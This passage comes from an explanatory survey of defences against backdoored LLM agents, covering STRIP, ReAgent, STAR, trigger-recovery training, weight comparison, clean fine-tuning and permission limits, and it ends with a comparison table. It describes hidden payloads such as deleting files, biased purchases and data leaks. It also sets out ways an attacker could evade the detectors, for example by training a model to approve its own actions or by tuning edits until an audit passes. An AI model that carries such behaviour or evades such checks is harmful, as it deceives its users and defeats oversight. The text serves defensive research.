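where `p(v)` is the probability of token `v`. A trigger should keep producing the same output whatever text surrounds it, so low entropy is suspicious. For inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, the entropy was 0.01 in the backdoored model and 0.79 in the clean one. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the values were 1.04 and 0.98, too close to be useful.

The difference arose because each text STRIP added was about 60 tokens long, which took longer inputs well past 90 tokens and set off the backdoor. A higher threshold would have kept the backdoor hidden. Wen and colleagues add that STRIP would have more difficulty detecting a backdoor active only at one exact length, or within a narrow range, because the added text could push the input past that length or range.

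A defender who suspects that input length triggers a backdoor can write requests with similar meanings at different lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour. For an agent, those lengths would have to cover the longest contexts it reaches in real work, including the text that web pages and tools add.

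## Checks on the whole trajectory and on the model

A defender who doesn't know what the trigger is or where it will appear can look for other evidence of a backdoor. The payload leaves traces in the trajectory, and a backdoor in the weights makes the model differ from a clean copy.

### Comparing the request, the thoughts and the actions

*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* proposes ReAgent, a defence that checks whether an agent's actions match its thoughts and whether those thoughts match the user's request. If a user asks an agent to find every error message in a log file and the agent deletes files instead, at least one of these pairs doesn't match.

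At each step, it compares the thought `t_i` with the action `a_i`:

`κ_exec(t_i, a_i) = 1` if they are consistent, and `0` otherwise

When the agent has finished, a language model `M` reads only the thoughts and reconstructs the request that must have led to them. ReAgent then compares this reconstruction, `q'`, with the real request, `q`:

`q' = M(t_1, ..., t_N)`

`κ_plan(q, q') = 1` if they ask for the same thing, and `0` otherwise

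A zero in either check raises an alarm. In the sneaker example, a backdoored agent's thoughts might lead to the reconstruction "buy black Adidas sneakers", even though the user never mentioned a brand.

The two checks are meant to catch a backdoor whether or not it changes the agent's thoughts. If it changes only the actions, they no longer match the thoughts. If it changes the thoughts as well, the reconstructed request should reveal the payload.

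By default, the agent's own model makes both comparisons, guided by a few worked examples. It also has to explain each verdict, which reduced false alarms from 38% to 6% in one test. Standard measures of text similarity did poorly because the real and reconstructed requests may differ by only a word or two.

The researchers tested ReAgent on the same backdoored agents as rephrasing and SelfCheckGPT. They had poisoned half of the agents' training data, which they consider a demanding test for a defence. The table gives the range across GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B.

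| Payload | Where it appears | Attacks that ReAgent missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting text files | Thought and action | 24–30% | 4–5% |
| Deleting text files | Action only | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Deleting database rows | Thought and action | 4–10% | 6–8% |
| Deleting database rows | Action only | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Buying Adidas sneakers | Thought and action | 12–37% | 16–24% |
| Buying Adidas sneakers | Action only | 10–48% | 12–22% |

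With GPT-3.5, one of the database attacks succeeded 4% of the time against ReAgent, 92% against SelfCheckGPT and 98% against rephrasing. Pruning, which removes weights close to zero to try to remove the backdoor, left attack success rates of 69% to 99% on the two open models. On GPT-4o, ReAgent missed 12% of the file-deletion attacks and had a false alarm rate of 6%.

The 4% is the share of attacks in which the malicious behaviour escaped detection, which is how the paper defines a successful attack. The planning check, which accounts for this result, runs only after the agent has finished, so in the other 96% of cases the owner would learn about the deletion but might still have lost the rows. The check on individual actions could prevent damage if the harness held each action until ReAgent had approved it.

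False alarms were most common in shopping, where a reconstructed request might say "within my price range" instead of the user's "below $40" and the model would treat this as a discrepancy. In the imaginary shop with 10,000 requests a day, 200 of them for sneakers, the GPT-3.5 rates for the backdoor in both thoughts and actions would give 176 correct alarms and about 1,670 false ones. Only about one alarm in ten would be genuine, but 176 explanations a day that all mention Adidas would be hard to overlook. A rare-string trigger that the attacker uses once would raise at most one alarm, possibly after the damage was done.

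### Payloads that fit the request

All three triggers in these experiments were in the user's request. ReAgent doesn't search for the trigger, so it should also work against observation triggers if the payload conflicts with the request, as when an agent processing an order sends the customer's data to an outside server. But the experiments didn't test this, and false alarms might be more common when an agent's thoughts depend heavily on what it observes.

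A payload that satisfies the request is harder to detect. The paper names the Adidas attack as a weakness because buying Adidas sneakers is one way to fill an order for sneakers. Yet ReAgent caught between 52% and 90% of these attacks, probably because the agents often wrote the brand name in their thoughts, which revealed the backdoor in the paper's published example.

An observation trigger makes even that clue ambiguous, because a clean agent that chose an Adidas pair for its price could produce almost identical thoughts. ReAgent would either miss the biased purchase or flag the unbiased one too.

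ReAgent has even less evidence for detecting the translation agent that favours one tool. The agent's thoughts imply a request for a translation, which is what the user wanted, and its actions match its thoughts. To detect the problem, the owner would need a list of trusted tools or a record of how often a clean agent uses each tool.

### Can a compromised model judge itself?

ReAgent can be criticized for relying on a backdoored model to check its own behavior. The planning check makes this worse by showing the model the user's request again, including any trigger. An attacker who expected the check could train the model to report no inconsistency whenever the trigger appears.

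The researchers assume that a backdoored agent still does its normal work and can analyse and explain its reasoning. They consider this realistic because nobody would deploy an agent without those abilities. Their results support the assumption for the attacks they tested, since the compromised models caught many of their own payloads.

However, this reply concerns what the model is able to do, while the objection is about what an attacker could train it to do. The attacks in the experiments followed designs published before ReAgent, so they weren't built to deceive it. The method allows a separate, trusted model to make the comparisons, which would answer most of the objection but require running a second model. A capable judge would probably also catch more attacks, since Llama3-8B, judging itself, missed more than the other two models did in all four database and shopping tests.

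### Looking for improbable reasoning

*STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses probabilities to find reasoning that a model would have been unlikely to write without a particular input. BadChain's extra step, which multiplies a correct result by 2.1, reads smoothly but makes little sense unless the prompt contains the attacker's altered examples.

For each token `r_t` of the reasoning, STAR calculates

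`s_t = log P(r_t | x, r_<t) − log P(r_t | r_<t)`

Here `x` is the whole input, including the prompt and the question, and `r_<t` is the reasoning so far. The same model computes both probabilities, first with the input and then without it, whereas CleanGen needs a second model for comparison. A high `s_t` means the input made the token much more likely.

Individual tokens often have high scores for harmless reasons, so STAR keeps a running total:

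`g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + s_t − k)`

The constant `k`, set to 2, keeps small increases from adding up. Suppose five consecutive tokens have scores of 5, 4, 1, 5 and 5. The running total is then 3, 5, 4, 7 and 10. The alarm threshold is 8.5, so STAR flags the reasoning at the fifth token. STAR ignores the first ten tokens of every response because the probabilities are unstable when there is little preceding text.

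Park and colleagues tested STAR on four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, five sets of reasoning problems and three attacks, including two versions of BadChain. All three attacks altered the prompt and left the weights unchanged. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, the AUROC was at least 98.9% in every test. At a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, STAR caught at least 98.9% of attacks. It took about 0.2 seconds per response on arithmetic problems with Llama 3, compared with 9 seconds for ONION.

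The threshold of 8.5 did not suit every case. For Qwen3 8B attacked through the system prompt, the F1 score was only 0.61 to 0.75, even though the AUROC was above 99%. A defender would therefore have to adjust the threshold for each model, for example by running STAR on harmless questions.

Results on the larger models were less consistent, and the paper's text and results table give different scores for some of them. According to the table, STAR caught 53% of system-prompt attacks on Llama 3.3 70B in one arithmetic test, at the same 5% false alarm rate. Chain-of-Scrutiny, an older method that checks whether a model's reasoning fits its answer, caught all of these attacks.

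Park and colleagues also tried an attack that distorts the reasoning from the beginning, to exploit the ten tokens that STAR ignores. Their results often, but not always, support their conclusion that an attacker can evade STAR only by making the attack less effective. On commonsense questions with Qwen3 8B, the AUROC fell to 46%, about as good as guessing, but the attack's success rate also fell by 87 percentage points. With Qwen3 32B on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several reasoning steps, the success rate rose by 3 points, and STAR caught only 25% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate.

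The tests did not include agents or backdoors trained into the weights. Park and colleagues expect STAR to work on trained backdoors too, because those also make an unlikely output probable when the trigger is in the input. This is plausible for a query trigger. But if a trained backdoor's trigger is in the reasoning itself, both probabilities in the formula are conditioned on the trigger, so the payload is likely with or without the input and `s_t` stays low.

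An agent's normal thoughts could also cause false alarms, because they contain product names, file paths and numbers from earlier observations, which a model would rarely guess without having read them. Whether a fixed `k` could compensate for this is an open question. STAR also needs token probabilities, so the provider of a closed model is better placed to run it than the user.

### Training a model to name its trigger

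A defender might be able to get a backdoored model to state any connection it has learned between trigger and payload, but simply asking doesn't work. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns that a trigger leads to a payload doesn't automatically learn that the payload comes from the trigger.

Their method adds two stages of training. The first reverses the examples in the poisoned training set, so that the model learns to produce the request from the response. The second uses reinforcement learning:

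1. The model receives a request that it should refuse, along with a prompt to guess its own trigger.
2. The software adds the guess to ten such requests and measures how often the payload appears.
3. Guesses that work earn a reward, which makes similar guesses more likely.

The reward is

`R = (R_ASR + R_ASR × R_length) / 2`

`R_ASR` is the share of the ten requests on which the guess worked, and `R_length` is higher for shorter guesses. Because the second term also contains `R_ASR`, a short guess that works on none of the requests earns no reward.

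Shen and colleagues tested five backdoors on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored the model's best guess out of five by its overlap with the real trigger, where 1 is an exact match. Average scores were at most 0.008 before the reinforcement learning and ranged from 0.54 to 1 afterwards. In four of the five cases, the model's guesses improved suddenly rather than gradually.

To repair the models, the researchers trained them further on requests that contained the recovered triggers, paired with safe responses. Attack success rates fell from between 54% and 100% to 5.1% or less. When the triggers came from an older search method instead, the rates stayed between 36% and 100%. The repair had side effects, including a 16-point drop in one model's score on a test for unnecessary refusals. The researchers also had a separate model check incoming requests for the recovered triggers,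 and it classified 89% to 100% of the requests correctly.

These results are strong, but the defender must know what the payload is and have the poisoned training data, which the reversal stage uses. A model provider that suspects its own dataset could meet both conditions, but someone who downloaded a finished shopping agent probably couldn't. If they already suspected that the agent preferred Adidas, swapping brand names on product listings would be a much easier test.

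The published prompts are also written for triggers in the request. The prompt for backdoors that bypass safety rules describes a hidden trigger "in the user request" that may activate the payload, and the reward comes from adding guesses to requests. To find an observation trigger, the defender would have to insert each guess into a web page or tool output and run the agent. Some triggers, such as a notification icon or the length of the context, can't be written as a phrase.

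The search can also find the wrong trigger. In the backdoored coding model, the training turned up many ordinary phrases that caused insecure code but weren't the planted trigger. This matters little for blocking the payload, but it is a problem for someone who wants to prove that a particular trigger was planted on purpose.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that uses two findings to reconstruct triggers. Poisoned models tend to memorise poisoning data, so a defender can extract examples of the backdoor. Triggers also produce distinctive patterns in the model's output probabilities and in its attention heads, the parts that relate tokens to one another. Extracting memorised data may be less useful against an edit like Lazarus, which changes a few neurons without training the whole model on poisoned examples.

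### Comparing the weights with a trusted original

Comparing a model's weights with the original's doesn't depend on where the trigger appears or what the payload is. If a downloaded model is supposed to be an exact copy, any difference from the original is suspicious. The comparison is harder to interpret when legitimate fine-tuning has changed many weights.

Microsoft's advice after the Lazarus research is to compare each version of a model with its declared base model before deployment and after every update. According to Help Net Security, ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while an implanted neuron tends to involve large changes to a small number of weight vectors. One way to measure this is

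`d_n = |w'_n − w_n| / |w_n|`

where `w_n` is the list of weights for neuron `n` in the original, `w'_n` is the list in the suspect copy, and the bars stand for the length of a vector.

Suppose that fine-tuning changes each of a layer's 12,000 neurons by 1%, and an attacker changes seven of them by 100%. The average change rises from 1% to about 1.06%, too little to notice. But the seven neurons each changed 100 times as much as the others, so sorting the neurons by `d_n` would put them at the top.

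A backdoor planted through ordinary fine-tuning, like the one in the Adidas agent, probably wouldn't stand out in this way, because its changes would be spread across the model like those of any other training. The comparison would show that somebody had trained the model, which the owner may already know, but not what the model had learned. It would show nothing if the trusted original contained the backdoor.

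Microsoft also recommends using advanced AI agents to audit weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, told Help Net Security that such agents can spot anomalous edits when asked to look for them. He added that reliable detection requires the original weights, and that no scan can prove a model safe.

In IT Pro, Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam objects that the announcement gives no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for this kind of audit. His complaint is about the announcement, not the research paper by Zeng and colleagues, which has its own section on detecting backdoors. He also points out that catching experimental edits doesn't show that an audit would catch an attacker who designs around the scanner.

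The second point is more serious. Microsoft says that Claude Code, running on Opus 4.5, discovered most of the Lazarus technique on its own. An attacker could presumably use a similar agent to audit an edit and keep adjusting it until the audit found nothing. One obvious adjustment would be to spread the change over more neurons, although this might weaken the backdoor or make the model worse at its ordinary work.

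### Further training on clean data

Owners often fine-tune the models they download. Wang and colleagues tested whether this removes the backdoor from their BadAgent models, using both a request trigger ("you know") and an observation trigger (a planted product). They also tested whether knowing which layers the attacker had trained helped.

| Trigger | Defender knows the layers | Average attack success before | Average attack success after |
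|---|---|---|---|
| "You know" in the request | Yes | 98.3% | 100% |
| "You know" in the request | No | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| Planted product in the shop | Yes | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| Planted product in the shop | No | 95.4% | 94.4% |

The clean training had practically no effect in any of these cases. ReAgent reports a similar result for a backdoored Llama 3 database agent. After up to three rounds of training on as many as 3,000 general chat examples, the attack still succeeded at least 93% of the time. Microsoft also cites earlier work by Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors from language models.

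A likely reason is that the clean data didn't contain the trigger. If a model already behaves well without the trigger, training on such cases corrects little and doesn't teach it how to respond when the trigger appears. The repairs by Shen and colleagues worked much better because they paired the recovered triggers with safe responses.

If this explanation is right, clean fine-tuning might work better against backdoors with common triggers. A shop's own records would include many sneaker orders for other brands, so training on them would directly contradict the Adidas backdoor. Such examples may already have weakened the version of that backdoor with a wider trigger. None of these studies tested such training as a defence against a backdoor already in the model.

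### Limiting what the agent can do

Permission limits reduce the harm a backdoor can cause but do not detect it. In the formula `A = n × r × s`, they leave the number of payloads `A` unchanged but make each one less damaging. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in isolated sandboxes, restricting outbound network traffic, and requiring a person to approve high-impact tool calls.

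Restrictions on network traffic would stop the script download in the Lazarus demonstration. A sandbox would limit what the script could reach if the download went through. Neither measure depends on whether the trigger was in a request, a server error or a memory record.

Restrictions on an agent's actions are less useful when the payload uses permissions the agent needs for its job. A shopping agent must be able to buy things, and the translation agent must be able to call translation tools. If the owner has approved the fake documentation service in the Back-Reveal attack, a restriction on outbound traffic won't stop the leak.

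Human approval has similar gaps. A person who sees an unexpected command to download a script has a good chance of stopping it and may discover the backdoor, but a customer who asked for black sneakers and sees a black Adidas pair at a reasonable price will probably approve the order. Microsoft's examples of high-impact calls are those that run commands or change permissions, so an ordinary search request containing personal data might never reach a reviewer. Requiring approval for every call would close that gap, but reviewers asked to approve hundreds of harmless searches may stop reading them.

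### What researchers have tested

The table covers these defences and the filters and detectors discussed earlier. "Tested" means researchers measured the defence in that situation, whatever the result. "Argued" means the defence's design gives a reason to expect the result, and "unknown" means these studies contain neither a measurement nor such a reason. The memory column covers backdoors whose rule is in a planted record. Weight comparison is marked "argued" because Microsoft's announcement included no detection rates.

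The last two columns separate payloads that conflict with the user's request, such as deleting a file or giving a wrong answer, from payloads that are consistent with it, such as favouring a particular brand or tool.

| Defence | Request trigger | Observation trigger | Reasoning trigger | Planted memory record | Payload conflicts with request | Payload fits request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
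| Word filters and rephrasing | Tested: weak against ordinary words | Argued: weak | Tested: missed it in chat models | Tested: rephrasing helped little | Tested: mostly weak | Tested: weak |
| DAN | Tested: weak | Tested: weak | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Tested: weak |
| Memory screening | Argued: no help | Argued: no help | Argued: no help | Tested: mixed | Tested: mixed | Unknown |
| ReAgent | Tested: caught most | Argued: should help | Unknown | Unknown | Tested: caught most | Tested: mixed for brands; argued: weak for tools |
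| STAR | Tested: strong on small models, mixed on large ones | Unknown | Argued: misses rules in the weights | Unknown | Tested: strong on small models, mixed on large ones | Unknown |
| Self-reported triggers | Tested: strong if the payload and training data are known | Unknown | Unknown | Argued: no help | Tested: strong | Unknown |
| Weight comparison | Argued: finds concentrated edits | Argued: finds concentrated edits | Argued: finds concentrated edits | Argued: no help | Argued: finds concentrated edits | Argued: finds concentrated edits |
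| Clean fine-tuning | Tested: no effect | Tested: no effect | Unknown | Argued: no help | Tested: no effect | Unknown |
| Permission limits and approval | Argued: less harm | Argued: less harm | Argued: less harm | Argued: less harm | Argued: less harm | Argued: little help |
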